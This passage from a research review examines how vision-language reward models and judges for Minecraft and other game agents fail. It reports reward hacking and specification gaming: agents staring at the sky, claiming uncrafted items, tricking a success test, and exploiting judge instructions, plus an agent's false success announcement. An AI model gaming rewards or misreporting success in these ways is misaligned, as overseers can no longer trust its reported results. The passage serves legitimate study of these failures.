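A similar mismatch appears among the models that supplied labels for VLM-AR3L. Phi-3.5 was 90% accurate on both the milking and shearing pairs, compared with 78% and 80% for Gemini. But agents trained with Phi-3.5's labels did worse at both tasks than those trained with Gemini's. Chance could explain the gap, since there were only three runs each and Phi-3.5's results varied widely. Still, accuracy on 100 fixed pairs did not predict which model's labels would produce the better agent in these runs.

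### General-purpose models as judges

General-purpose models can also judge whole episodes or finished buildings. In an early example, *Creative Agents* (2023) asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, which of two Minecraft buildings shown side by side was better. The prompt told the model to consider whether each building matched the instruction, how complex it was, how it looked, and whether it had rooms and entrances.

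The 2025 version of MCU extends this approach to videos of play. In its system, AutoEval, GPT-4o writes criteria for the task. It then looks at one frame in every 30 and grades the episode from "very poor" to "excellent" on six aspects, including progress, efficiency and creativity. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse without task-specific criteria.

To test AutoEval, Zheng and colleagues recruited 20 expert players and collected 500 episodes of 60 tasks, some played by agents and some by people. The experts compared pairs of episodes of the same task. After excluding pairs that the experts called a tie or equally bad, 236 remained. The table gives F1 scores in percent for predicting which episode the experts preferred.

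| Judge | Survive | Build | Craft | Mine | Explore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| AutoEval with MiniCPM | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
| AutoEval with JarvisVLA | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
| AutoEval with GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o was far better on average, but MineCLIP equalled it on mining, the category closest to gathering resources. Mining clips usually show the target block up close, which may suit a model that is good at recognising objects. JarvisVLA, an open model, did better than both. But the 236 pairs were spread across the categories, so each score is based on a few dozen comparisons. The zero for exploration may also look worse than it is, because a model can get an F1 score of zero by always choosing the second video.

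Zheng and colleagues also asked for ratings of single episodes. For task progress, AutoEval's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.78, compared with 0.83 between one expert and another. For creativity, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.69. On this sample, GPT-4o agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with one another.

MCU reports 91.5% agreement with human judgement. This is the average F1 score over all six aspects, and the score for task progress, the aspect closest to success, is 84%. Leaving out ties also made the comparison easier, whereas a reward used for training would often have to compare episodes of almost equal quality.

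Some building tasks need no learned judge. In *MineCEraft*, Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 723 construction instructions whose results a program can check. Checking by program works only when the instruction specifies the result precisely.

### Clips that an agent would seek out

None of these tests measures accuracy on the footage an agent would produce when trained to get high scores from the reward model. A reward model that wrongly accepts 1% of failed episodes would make about one such mistake in a test with 100 failures, and would look almost perfect. But if an agent failed 10,000 times during training, the same model would give a high reward to about 100 of those failures, and the learning algorithm would make the rewarded behaviour more likely. By the end of training, the agent might mostly repeat that behaviour, and the reward model could be wrong about most of its episodes.

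A test of chicken hunting would probably include few clips of empty sky, so MineCLIP could have passed such a test and still rewarded the agent that looked at the sky instead of hunting chickens.

A reward model can become less accurate on unfamiliar footage, even when no agent is exploiting its mistakes. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) fine-tuned a general-purpose model to judge whether robots had completed their tasks. On new episodes from a familiar type of robot, the model scored a success higher than a failure 99.3% of the time. On episodes from laboratories and robots it had not seen in training, it did so 89.0% of the time, slightly below the 90.0% for the same model without fine-tuning.

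A better test of a Minecraft reward model would use clips from agents trained on that model's reward, taken at several points during training and labeled by people or the game's code. Jiang and Lu came closest, using 10,000 steps per task from trained agents, but they measured distance rather than success. The agents that Zheng and colleagues evaluated had not trained on AutoEval's scores, although MCU's software lets researchers use those scores as a reward. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts might drop if an agent were trained on its scores.

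## Which gathering behaviours faulty rewards reinforce

Jiang and colleagues used official MineCLIP's reward to train agents to hunt a chicken, but the agents learned to look at the sky instead and had a success rate of 0.0%. Few reports describe what a Minecraft agent learned to do from a faulty video-language reward. Most of the other evidence comes from simpler games and from a Minecraft agent with a hand-written reward, so linking a flaw in a reward model to a gathering behaviour takes some inference.

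### The agent that looked at the sky

Jiang and colleagues conclude that looking at the sky must earn a high MineCLIP reward, and they attribute this to training transcripts that don't match the video. For example, if a player talks about chickens while the camera points elsewhere, the model may learn to connect the word with the wrong picture.

Their evidence for this is one comparison, in which agents trained with the same architecture on cleaned data succeeded 15.3% of the time and behaved more sensibly. But the standard error is 10.6 points across four runs, which would fit one agent succeeding about 45% of the time, another about 15%, and two never succeeding. A t-test against zero gives a p-value of about 0.25. The cleaned data was also skewed towards clips with large targets, so better transcripts were not the only change. Jiang and colleagues did not publish the rewards for frames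 of sky, which would have been the most direct check.

The reward formula could produce the same behaviour without any bad transcripts. DIRECT depends on how well a clip fits the prompt compared with the negative prompts, even if the clip fits none of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a clip of empty sky scores 21 for "hunt a chicken" and 20 for each of three other prompts. The probability is then e / (e + 3), or 0.48, and the agent receives 0.23 per step after the correction for guessing. A small, meaningless difference in scores can therefore become a steady reward.

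Looking at the sky, like staring at an animal in these experiments, could not have earned as much reward as a kill, so the agent was probably stuck. Each camera action turned the view by 30 degrees, so three could turn it from the horizon to straight up, where the agent cannot hit chickens. An agent that spends its time looking up is unlikely to make the first kill, from which it could learn that killing earns more.

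### Reversed, negated and shortened instructions

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used three games to study rewards for behaviour that does not fulfil the task, which they call false positive rewards. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, where the player collects materials, makes tools, and needs food and water. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari platform game with keys, ladders and deadly falls. In their Minigrid task, the agent has to touch objects in several rooms in the right order.

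In each game, the agent followed a written walkthrough one instruction at a time, and two reward models scored its progress. Pixl2R compares the latest frame with the instruction, while ELLM- uses the change in the scene over a stretch of play. Both used CLIP fine-tuned on expert play from the game, with 80,000 examples each for Crafter and Minigrid but only about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

Huang and colleagues then took matching pairs of play and instructions and altered them so that they no longer matched:

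- They played the frames in reverse.
- They negated the instruction, so that "do" became "do not do".
- They joined two pairs together and swapped the order of either the play or the instructions.
- They joined two pairs and cut half of the play or half of the text.

The altered pairs still got high similarity scores in all three games, even though the fine-tuning had included similar pairs as examples of mismatches. The scores depended more on the objects and words in a pair than on what happened or in what order. MineCLIP was not tested. Its attention version can use frame order, but the random mismatches in its training were much easier to reject than a reversed clip.

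The shortened pairs are probably the most important for gathering. If the instruction is to make shears and then shear a sheep, a model with this weakness could give a high score for doing only one of the two.

### Are false positives worse than missed rewards?

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives, where the agent does the right thing and gets no reward. Their theory treats the model's score as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. If the only true reward is 1 point at the goal, a position n steps away is worth γⁿ. With γ = 0.95, a position that seems to be 10 steps away seems to be worth 0.60. If the agent has skipped an instruction and actually needs 30 steps to go back and finish, the position is worth only 0.21.

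They build on an earlier result about training with such estimates. Let h(s) be the estimated value of state s. The result limits the error that the estimates introduce, provided that in every state some action satisfies

r + γ × (average h of the next state) ≥ h(s)

where r is the game's own reward for the action. This means that the estimate for each state has to be backed up by the estimates for the states that can follow it. A single overestimate can break the condition. The damage can also grow, because the agent is drawn to overrated states and may find more of them nearby.

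The argument assumes that completing an instruction corresponds to reaching a definite state. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for models like ELLM- that score a stretch of play. Even without a guarantee, learning won't necessarily be slower.

Missed rewards can also break the condition. Suppose h(s) is correctly 0.60, but the model misses the agent's progress in every possible next state and estimates each at 0. With no immediate reward, the left side is 0, so the condition fails even though the model has overestimated nothing. The proof therefore covers estimates that are low in a consistent way, but not every pattern of missed rewards.

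The experiments provide better evidence. In Montezuma's Revenge, Huang and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with simulated ones that read the agent's position from the game, so they could add one kind of error at a time. The agent had to get through three rooms and leave by a particular door. Most versions also had an exploration bonus, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The learning score in the table is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so agents that learn sooner score higher.

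| Extra reward | Reached the exit | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | all failed |
| Exploration bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect instruction reward | 100% | 0.287 |
| Exploration bonus and perfect instruction reward | 100% | 0.608 |
| Exploration bonus and small rewards for getting near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Exploration bonus and instruction rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

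Agents given the small extra rewards reached dead ends more often, for example by falling off a cliff when the fall took them close to a target. When the order of instructions no longer mattered, agents repeatedly pursued the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key that opens it. They could have earned more by following every instruction, but most never learned this.

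Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only an exploration bonus as the extreme case of false negatives, since it gets no reward for any instruction. It did far better than the two agents with false positives. But the agent in the first row also got no instruction rewards, and it never succeeded, while a perfect instruction reward was enough to get it to the exit every time. Missing rewards seem to do little harm only if something else leads the agent to explore.

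In another test, they either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added one-off rewards of 0.1 at the same percentage of the map's locations. The added rewards hurt performance more, but the same percentage doesn't mean the same amount of error, because a map has many more locations than subgoals.

### Exploration bonuses and the BiMI reward

The learned reward models also did worse than an exploration bonus called DEIR. The table gives a score based on how often the agent completes each subtask. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between games.

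| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
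| ELLM- with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In Crafter and Minigrid, agents did better with no extra reward than with either unmodified reward model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the problem in Crafter was the walkthrough, which gave a fixed route to a diamond and didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. False positives therefore don't fully explain the low Crafter scores.

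In earlier tests, about 98% of the pairs that the Crafter models accepted were correct, although the F1 scores published alongside are lower than that figure would imply. The agents still learned poorly, which Huang and colleagues attribute to play that differed from the expert recordings. A fixed set of clips is a poor test of a Minecraft reward model for the same reason.

The proposed remedy, BiMI, has two parts. The first replaces the continuous score with a single reward when similarity passes a threshold, which is calibrated so that at least 90% of correct pairs should pass. The agent then moves on to the next instruction, so it can't accumulate reward by staying in a situation that the model slightly overrates.

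The second part reduces the reward for any instruction that the model thinks the agent is fulfilling very often:

r = max(b − p, 0)

Here b is 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of steps on which it passed in the previous round of training. If the model detected "climb the ladder" on 40% of steps in that round, the reward for climbing it falls to 0.6. DIRECT also subtracts a baseline, but it depends only on the number of prompts, whereas BiMI's changes with how often the model detects the instruction.

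Averaged over the three games, BiMI improved the score by 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-, mostly because of Minigrid. It worked best alongside DEIR. That combination beat DEIR alone by more than 50% in Montezuma's Revenge, but was only slightly better in Minigrid and clearly worse in Crafter.

Crafter is the closest of the three to Minecraft, and there BiMI lowered the scores of both reward models. The one-off reward alone had raised them slightly, from 9.4 to 10.7 for Pixl2R and from 10.8 to 11.1 for ELLM-. BiMI's second part, the correction, caused the loss. Huang and colleagues explain that it reduces the reward for actions players must repeat to survive, such as drinking. Gathering in Minecraft is repetitive too, so a correction like this might discourage an agent from collecting enough logs. Huang and colleagues also caution that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards, which may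 exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that some reward for partial success can help an agent explore.

### Crafting tables that did not exist

Hand-written rewards, including the item rewards used to train the VPT agent, can fail in similar ways. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories of unexpected AI behaviour, describes how one version of the agent obtained rewards for items it hadn't made.

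In Video PreTraining (VPT), the agent clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory before the game had filled in the crafting grid. The item then appeared in its inventory without being crafted or using any materials. The reward function counted it as obtained, but the agent couldn't use it. Without a real crafting table, the agent couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, so it never reached the later rewards. The paper suggests that this was the main reason training directly from the general imitation model failed.

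The exploit did not appear when the starting model had been trained further on the first few minutes of human games. The paper suggests that this model already knew how to craft properly, so it reached the more valuable items that need a working crafting table. After that, the trick would lose the agent more reward than it gained.

The general model succeeded much less often. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the human players OpenAI hired. When an agent completes a task this rarely, training has few real successes to reinforce instead of a shortcut.

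A larger reward for using the item, as in MineDojo's tech tree tasks, would probably have helped. But a video-language model could easily make the same mistake as VPT's reward, because the fake item appears in the inventory just as a real one does.

Even a hand-written success test can be wrong. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent in NetHack, a dungeon game, that had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. It stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters. When a monster looked like the Oracle, the game's test recorded a success, which is how the agent reached a 40% success rate. A learned reward had guided its exploration, but the error was in the hand-written test.

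More capable agents may find more of these loopholes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed hand-written rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemics, blood sugar control and an Atari game. With five of the nine, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour. VPT's early-game version is a counterexample, because its greater knowledge of crafting made it less likely to exploit the reward.

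### An error of the policy: the villager and the tree

Some strange behaviours have causes other than the reward. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretability in Action* that the trained VPT agent sometimes attacks a villager, a peaceful computer-controlled character, as if it were a tree. They placed a villager in brown clothes under leaves and logs and held it in place with invisible blocks. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches.

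VPT was rewarded for obtaining items, and killing a villager doesn't produce a log. The agent attacked a villager because it had learned to hit brown upright shapes under green leaves, which were nearly always tree trunks in training. Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. A better reward function would fix it only if training also included situations in which villagers and trees look alike.

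The setup was contrived, since villagers that could move ran away and the agent stopped pursuing them. Jucys and colleagues studied only one trained version of VPT, and another training run might have produced an agent that doesn't make this mistake. When they let the agent attack only if it gave that action a probability of at least 99%, it left the villager alone and still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then it got stuck trying to dig through the grass.

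Policy errors would be harder to tell apart from reward errors in an agent trained on MineCLIP, because the policy and the reward share an image encoder. Researchers could check by scoring the footage with the reward model. If hitting the villager scores as highly for "chop a tree" as hitting a trunk does, the reward is also wrong.

### From flaws to gathering behaviour

The middle column of this table is inference. The last column gives the closest observation, which often comes from another game.

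| Flaw in the reward | Likely effect on gathering | Closest observation |
|---|---|---|
| High reward whenever the resource is visible | Staying near it instead of collecting it | Fan and colleagues' agents stared at static objects such as portals |
| Only the last 16 frames count | No incentive to stop once there is enough | None in these experiments |
| Some actions are rarely narrated | Neglect of steps that players don't mention | Agents hunted chickens somewhat better with cleaner transcripts |
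| Little useful signal from crafting menus | Gathering materials without using them | VPT's fake crafting, under a different kind of reward |
| Credit for steps in the wrong order | Going to a resource without the right tool | Agents in Montezuma's Revenge went to the door without the key |
| Lower reward for frequent actions | Collecting too little | BiMI lowered scores in Crafter |

A reward for visibility is particularly unsuited to gathering because collecting a resource often removes it from view. Hunting removes the cow, for example, although milking doesn't. If the task is to kill several cows and the agent earns 0.15 per step while one is visible, killing the only cow in sight and taking 100 steps to find another loses it about 9.5 points after discounting. A bonus only for finishing the whole task might not offset that loss, especially if the agent has never finished it. The same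 problem would arise with a lone tree in a plain. The published hunting experiments can't test this because one kill completed the task.

The short window also makes it hard to tell whether the agent has gathered enough. At four actions per second, 16 frames cover four seconds. A clip of the agent picking up its ninth bone looks much like a clip of it picking up its first, even if the task was to get eight. The count might be visible among the items at the bottom of the screen, but the digits would be tiny in a frame of 160 × 256 pixels, and none of the tests of MineCLIP checked whether it can read them. A success test in code can count the bones, so this flaw matters most when the learned model is the only measure of success.

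MineCLIP's reliance on narration may also favour some actions over others. Players have more reason to mention finding diamonds or fighting a zombie than walking over a dropped item, which picks it up automatically. If so, the reward would be more reliable for approaching and hitting a resource than for collecting the item it drops. Researchers could easily test this by comparing how often transcripts mention each action with the model's accuracy on that action, but Jiang and colleagues did not report such a test when they cleaned the data.

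The method used to clean the training videos may have made crafting harder to recognise. It kept only the best-matching segment of each clip, which probably removed some footage of players using their inventories, and it favoured large targets over small ones such as menu icons. These choices made sense for hunting and milking, but an agent trained on the resulting reward might get much better guidance for collecting logs than for turning them into planks.

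Hitting iron ore with a wooden pickaxe looks almost the same as hitting it with a stone one, but yields no iron. A reward model that mostly recognises the ore would reward both. The agent could then skip making a stone pickaxe and keep hitting ore without getting any iron, like the agents that went to the locked door without a key.

### Would an agent hoard?

Hoarding means collecting more of a resource than the task has any use for. A reward for visibility is unlikely to cause hoarding, because it favours leaving resources where they are. Hoarding requires a reward for each act of collection, a supply that lasts, and no greater reward for moving on.

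Agents in other games have exploited rewards of this kind. Dharna and colleagues describe how a boat in the racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damaging the enemy let its shields recover so that they could damage the shields again. Many NetHack agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters because that raised their score.

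These agents repeated a rewarded action without accumulating anything. The same could happen in Minecraft. An agent with one bucket could milk a cow, drink the milk to empty the bucket, and milk the cow again. A reward model that sees only the last few seconds might give every round the same high score, even though the agent would never hold more than one bucket of milk.

No hoarding was reported in the experiments with video-language rewards in Minecraft, but the agents had little opportunity for it. The programmatic gathering tasks ended when the agent succeeded, and most of the agents could not craft or store items. VPT, which played much longer games with a hand-written reward, showed no sign of hoarding at the start of its episodes. According to Jucys and colleagues, it usually chopped four logs and then started crafting.

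In one episode, the agent VPT gathered wood that it didn't need. It started with enough logs for a crafting table, but it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them on the ground and went to look for trees. This didn't happen again for more than 500 episodes. In most of the others, VPT used the logs it had. The rare failures look more like VPT repeating a familiar opening routine than trying to build up a stock, since it threw away the wood it already had.

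## General-purpose models that set tasks and score the results

A universal reward function would return a reward for any task a person can put into words. MineCLIP accepts any prompt but first had to be trained on Minecraft footage, and *VLM-AR3L* used a general-purpose model only to label images for one task at a time. Google DeepMind has tried using general-purpose models directly as the reward function, with CLIP in 2023 and Gemini in 2025.

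### Off-the-shelf CLIP as the only reward

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents in a simulated home called Playhouse and on an emulated Android phone. The agent had to find an object, lift it, or place it near another object in the home, and open a particular app on the phone. Each family of tasks had its own agent, but a single agent could learn thousands of written goals. The researchers did not fine-tune CLIP for either environment, and they used the true success signal only to evaluate the agents on goals left out of training.

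The reward starts from the same kind of probability as MineCLIP's. CLIP compares the picture with the given goal and a fixed set of other goals, and P is the share that the given goal receives. Baumli and colleagues then apply a threshold, β:

r = 1 if P > β, and 0 otherwise

The episode ends as soon as the agent earns the point, so it can't collect more by staring. In the invented sheep example, P was 0.40 with the sheep in view and 0.80 during shearing. If β is 0.6, staring for 200 steps earns nothing, while approaching for 20 steps and then shearing earns about 0.82 points after discounting. But the reward is sparse again and no longer guides the agent towards the sheep.

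A false positive also matters more, because a single one gives the agent the full reward and ends the episode. If CLIP's score wrongly passed the threshold on 1% of steps, independently at each step, an agent that did nothing useful would get the reward in 87% of 200-step episodes.

In experiments by Baumli and colleagues, CLIP's reward and true success rose together, with a consistent gap between them. They never saw true success fall while CLIP's reward kept rising, though they note that this holds only for the amount of training they did.

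As the reward models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they recognised success in recorded play more accurately, and agents trained on their rewards succeeded more often. Jiang and colleagues found a much weaker link between a model's test scores and the performance of agents trained with it, but they had tested how well the model matched clips with transcripts, which is less like what the reward has to do than recognising success is.

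The wording of the goal also mattered. "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", perhaps because CLIP was trained on captions, which describe pictures and are seldom phrased as commands.

The original CLIP failed completely on Fan and colleagues' animal and monster tasks, but household objects and app screens probably look more like its training pictures than Minecraft scenes do. It is also possible to tell from a single picture whether an agent has lifted an object or opened an app, unlike whether it has collected eight bones.

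### How SIMA 2 learned to play

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays 3D games as a person would, by viewing the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The agent is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's general-purpose model. The SIMA team fine-tuned it mostly on recordings of people playing, along with dialogue and reasoning generated by a larger Gemini model.

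Fine-tuning was essential, because without it Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro only 7.0%. But a model that plays badly may still be able to judge whether another player has completed a task, such as picking berries.

The agent then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with a verification function, which is code that checks for success. This stage covered the ten training environments, seven of which are commercial games, such as Valheim. A learned scorer was used only afterwards, in environments where the agent had not trained before.

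### The self-improvement loop

The full loop uses three models: the agent, a Gemini model that sets tasks, and a Gemini model that scores the results.

1. The task setter proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from its current situation in the game.
2. The agent attempts the task while the system records a video.
3. The scorer rates the whole video from 0 to 100 using a written rubric, and a score of 50 or more counts as success.
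4. The attempt and its score go into a bank of the agent's own experience.
5. The agent trains on this bank, and the improved version collects the next round of attempts.

The agent can improve this way without new human recordings. According to Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025), published a month before the paper, it can do so even on tasks it previously failed. The paper does not specify how training uses the scores, for example whether the agent copies only successful attempts or also learns from partial successes.

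Scoring whole attempts removes some of MineCLIP's problems. The agent doesn't get extra reward for each second it spends near a sheep, and the score can reflect events from well before the last 16 frames. The rubric also penalises unnecessary actions, which should discourage an agent from gathering wood long after it has enough.

But one score per attempt gives the agent little information about which actions helped. The loop partly makes up for this by starting with an agent that can already play similar games and giving it tasks within its reach. An untrained policy like the one Fan and colleagues started with would probably produce too few good attempts to learn from.

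### How people checked the scorer

People compared pairs of recordings from a small set and judged which one in each pair accomplished the task better. The SIMA team then adjusted the scorer's prompt until its scores agreed with these judgments. *SIMA 2* does not report how often the adjusted scorer agreed with people, on these pairs or on new ones, or its rates of false positives and missed successes. Zheng and colleagues did publish agreement figures for their GPT-4o judge in Minecraft.

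Preference pairs also can't determine what score should count as success. A scorer that gives 80 to the better attempt and 60 to the worse one has ranked them correctly, even if both failed. The team also collected yes-or-no success ratings, partly to calibrate reward models, but mentions only the preference pairs when describing this scorer.

Combining several criteria into one score also risks letting a high score on one criterion make up for failing the task. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) criticises rewards that allow this for appearance or physical realism. SIMA 2's rubric covers both task completion and directness. Suppose completion is worth up to 60 points and directness up to 40. An agent that walks straight to a berry bush and stops might get 15 points for partial completion and 40 for directness. Its total of 55 would count as success, although it has picked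 no berries. The SIMA 2 paper doesn't give the real weights, so it is unclear whether the rubric allows this.

### Results in ASKA

The main test was ASKA, a Viking survival game in which players gather materials, build a village and assign work to its inhabitants. ASKA was not among the training games. It only entered early access in 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained much less of it than of Minecraft.

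The SIMA team first left out the task setter and used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, picking up sticks, putting out a campfire, walking to a rain collector and opening a workshop's menu. The agent initially scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

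As with MineCLIP on the creative tasks, the Gemini model that supplied the reward also judged the results, so the rising scores could partly reflect its errors. The scoring also complicates the comparison with people, because a person who finishes the task but looks around on the way could lose points for directness. The team had separate tests for ASKA that read on-screen text. Results from those tests before and after self-improvement would have been a better check.

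The second experiment used the full loop, including the task setter. A person then guided the trained agent through ASKA's tech tree with written instructions. Within an hour of play, the agent had built a shelter, getting much further than SIMA 2 had before self-improvement. This is stronger evidence of real learning, because whether the agent built a shelter doesn't depend on how the scorer rates the video. The result doesn't show that the agent could plan the route itself, since a person chose each instruction.

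The team also ran the loop in scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that produces playable worlds from a description, again with Gemini scoring the results. The agent practised mostly navigation tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and often gained 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes that it had not practised in.

### How much of the practice was gathering

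For the full loop in ASKA, the SIMA team prompted the task setter to focus on skills that help a player progress: resource gathering, crafting, menu use and building. *SIMA 2* does not report how many tasks of each kind the task setter proposed, or how many involved wood, stone or food, so gathering's share of the practice can't be determined from the paper.

The mix of tasks also changed during training. The setter received the scorer's results and could set more tasks that used the agent's weaker skills. For example, the agent struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which differs from those in the training games, until the setter gave it more practice with that menu.

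This link means that scoring errors can affect what the agent practises, as well as which behaviour gets rewarded. If the scorer counts hitting a tree as collecting wood, the setter may treat the skill as learned and move on before the agent has picked up any logs. If the scorer fails to detect logs that the agent collected, the setter may keep assigning wood-collecting tasks. The paper reports no examples of either error.

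In the training games, SIMA 2 nearly matched people at interacting with and moving objects, but it was still behind them in some other skills, including resource gathering. These results came from human raters and automatic tests, so they don't depend on Gemini's scores.

### Minecraft as a test

SIMA 2 did not train in Minecraft, either with the Gemini scorer or with coded success checks. The table shows where its training signals came from and how the SIMA team measured the results.

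| Environment | Training | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten training environments | Human play, then reinforcement learning with coded checks | Game state, on-screen text or human raters |
| ASKA | Self-improvement with Gemini's scores | Gemini's scores, and progress through the tech tree |
| Genie 3 | Self-improvement with Gemini's scores | Gemini's scores |
| MineDojo | None | Game state |

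The test used 50 of MineDojo's 1,581 programmatic tasks, drawn from the harvest, tech tree and combat categories. Each task had 15 random seeds, for a total of 750 attempts. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 tasks. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, and its success rate was more than 10 percentage points lower.

The paper does not break the success rate down by category. The successes it describes include harvesting coal, cobblestone and logs, and combat with spiders, zombies and skeletons. It gives no success rate for the tech tree tasks, which would show most clearly whether the agent can use what it gathers. It is also unclear from the names of the harvest tasks how much work they involved, since collecting coal is much easier if the agent starts with a pickaxe.

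The count of 26 may include tasks that SIMA 2 rarely completes. If one success in 15 attempts was enough, a task with a true success rate of 5% would have a 54% chance of being included.

People who had played other video games but never Minecraft succeeded about 19% of the time on their first attempts at 16 of the tasks. The SIMA team cautions against comparing them directly with the agent, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly. Minecraft was new to SIMA 2 only in that the agent had never practised playing it, since Gemini had learned a great deal about the game from its general training data.

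None of the 50 tasks was creative, so the test provides little evidence about the tasks that most need a universal reward function, such as building a haunted house.

### Successors in 2026

A similar loop for Minecraft would need a large supply of tasks and a judge that can score attempts at them. MCU has 3,452 basic tasks, which its software can combine into endless new ones, and an automatic judge, but Zheng and colleagues used both only to evaluate agents.

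*Reward-Zero* (2026) also aims for a reward that works across domains. It uses language embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, to compare the task description with the agent's experience, and turns the result into a continuous "sense of completion". This resembles MineCLIP's approach, so it could have the same trouble distinguishing a finished task from a scene that merely contains the right things.

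Other systems score results without a model's judgement. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the model that proposes a task must first complete it, and the system saves the resulting state. A second model then attempts the task, and the system checks its result against the saved state. This rules out impossible tasks, but it requires access to the environment's state, which commercial games rarely expose.

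Mirror, the agent in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), obtained an iron pickaxe in Minecraft by learning from its own play, without any reward or recordings of expert actions. This shows that self-improvement can get an agent well into the tech tree. However, people had supplied the plan for what to gather by writing rules that determined Mirror's next subgoal based on its inventory and health.

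When a model acts as judge, its mistakes can accumulate. *RSIAgent* (2026) describes an agent that explores new environments and stores what it learns, and lists among its limitations that a wrong verdict can carry over into later exploration and the agent's memory. SIMA 2's loop has the same risk because each version trains on attempts that Gemini has scored.

Of these systems, the one that got furthest in Minecraft used no reward model. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, which is MineDojo's playthrough task. The agents wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters and won on the game's easy setting after 27 hours and 605 deaths. They divided up the gathering themselves, with one collecting food and flint while another mined diamonds.

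The agents' programs read the exact position of every nearby block, even those behind solid rock, so the agents didn't have to interpret a picture. Faldor and colleagues consider playing from the screen, as SIMA 2 does, much harder. The win appears in the server's log, and a fifth agent watched for cheating and found none.

An agent that can write and talk could also mislead a judge with words. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that such agents can exploit loopholes in a language model's judging instructions and pass without doing the task. Agents can also mislead a judge by accident. During the dragon run, one agent's program falsely announced a success in the chat, and the agent corrected it two minutes later. A judge that relied on the chat could have rewarded the false announcement. The evidence for the win was an advancement, which the game awards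 regardless of what the agents write in the chat.

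## Whether agents trained on many tasks share gathering routines

A gathering routine is shared if agents use it for different final tasks, such as chopping a tree at the start of both building a house and crafting a diamond sword. An agent that begins many tasks with the same actions may be reusing a routine. If practising some gathering tasks helps an agent learn a new one faster, it is using something it learned from the earlier tasks. If researchers disable the part of the network that an agent uses to approach cows, and it can no longer approach sheep either, the two tasks depend on the same internal skill.

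Matching behaviour is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for shared routines, because the tasks may leave the agent no choice. Two agents that share no routines will both chop a tree if both need planks. Faster learning is better evidence, but it may come from skills that have little to do with gathering, such as walking and pointing the camera. The agent in *SIMA 2*, which plays a wide variety of 3D games, might learn a new gathering task quickly just because it already has those skills. Tests on the network itself would give the most direct evidence, but Fan and colleagues reported none for their MineCLIP agents.

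### One agent for all twelve tasks

Fan and colleagues compared their agents for each group of four tasks with a single agent trained on all twelve. To save computation, they trained the single agent to copy successful episodes that their self-imitation method had collected. The table gives success rates in percent, with the spread across three seeds.

| Task | Separate agents for each group | One agent for all twelve |
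|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 91.5 ± 0.7 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 46.8 ± 3.7 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 73.5 ± 0.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 27.0 ± 1.0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 72.1 ± 1.3 |
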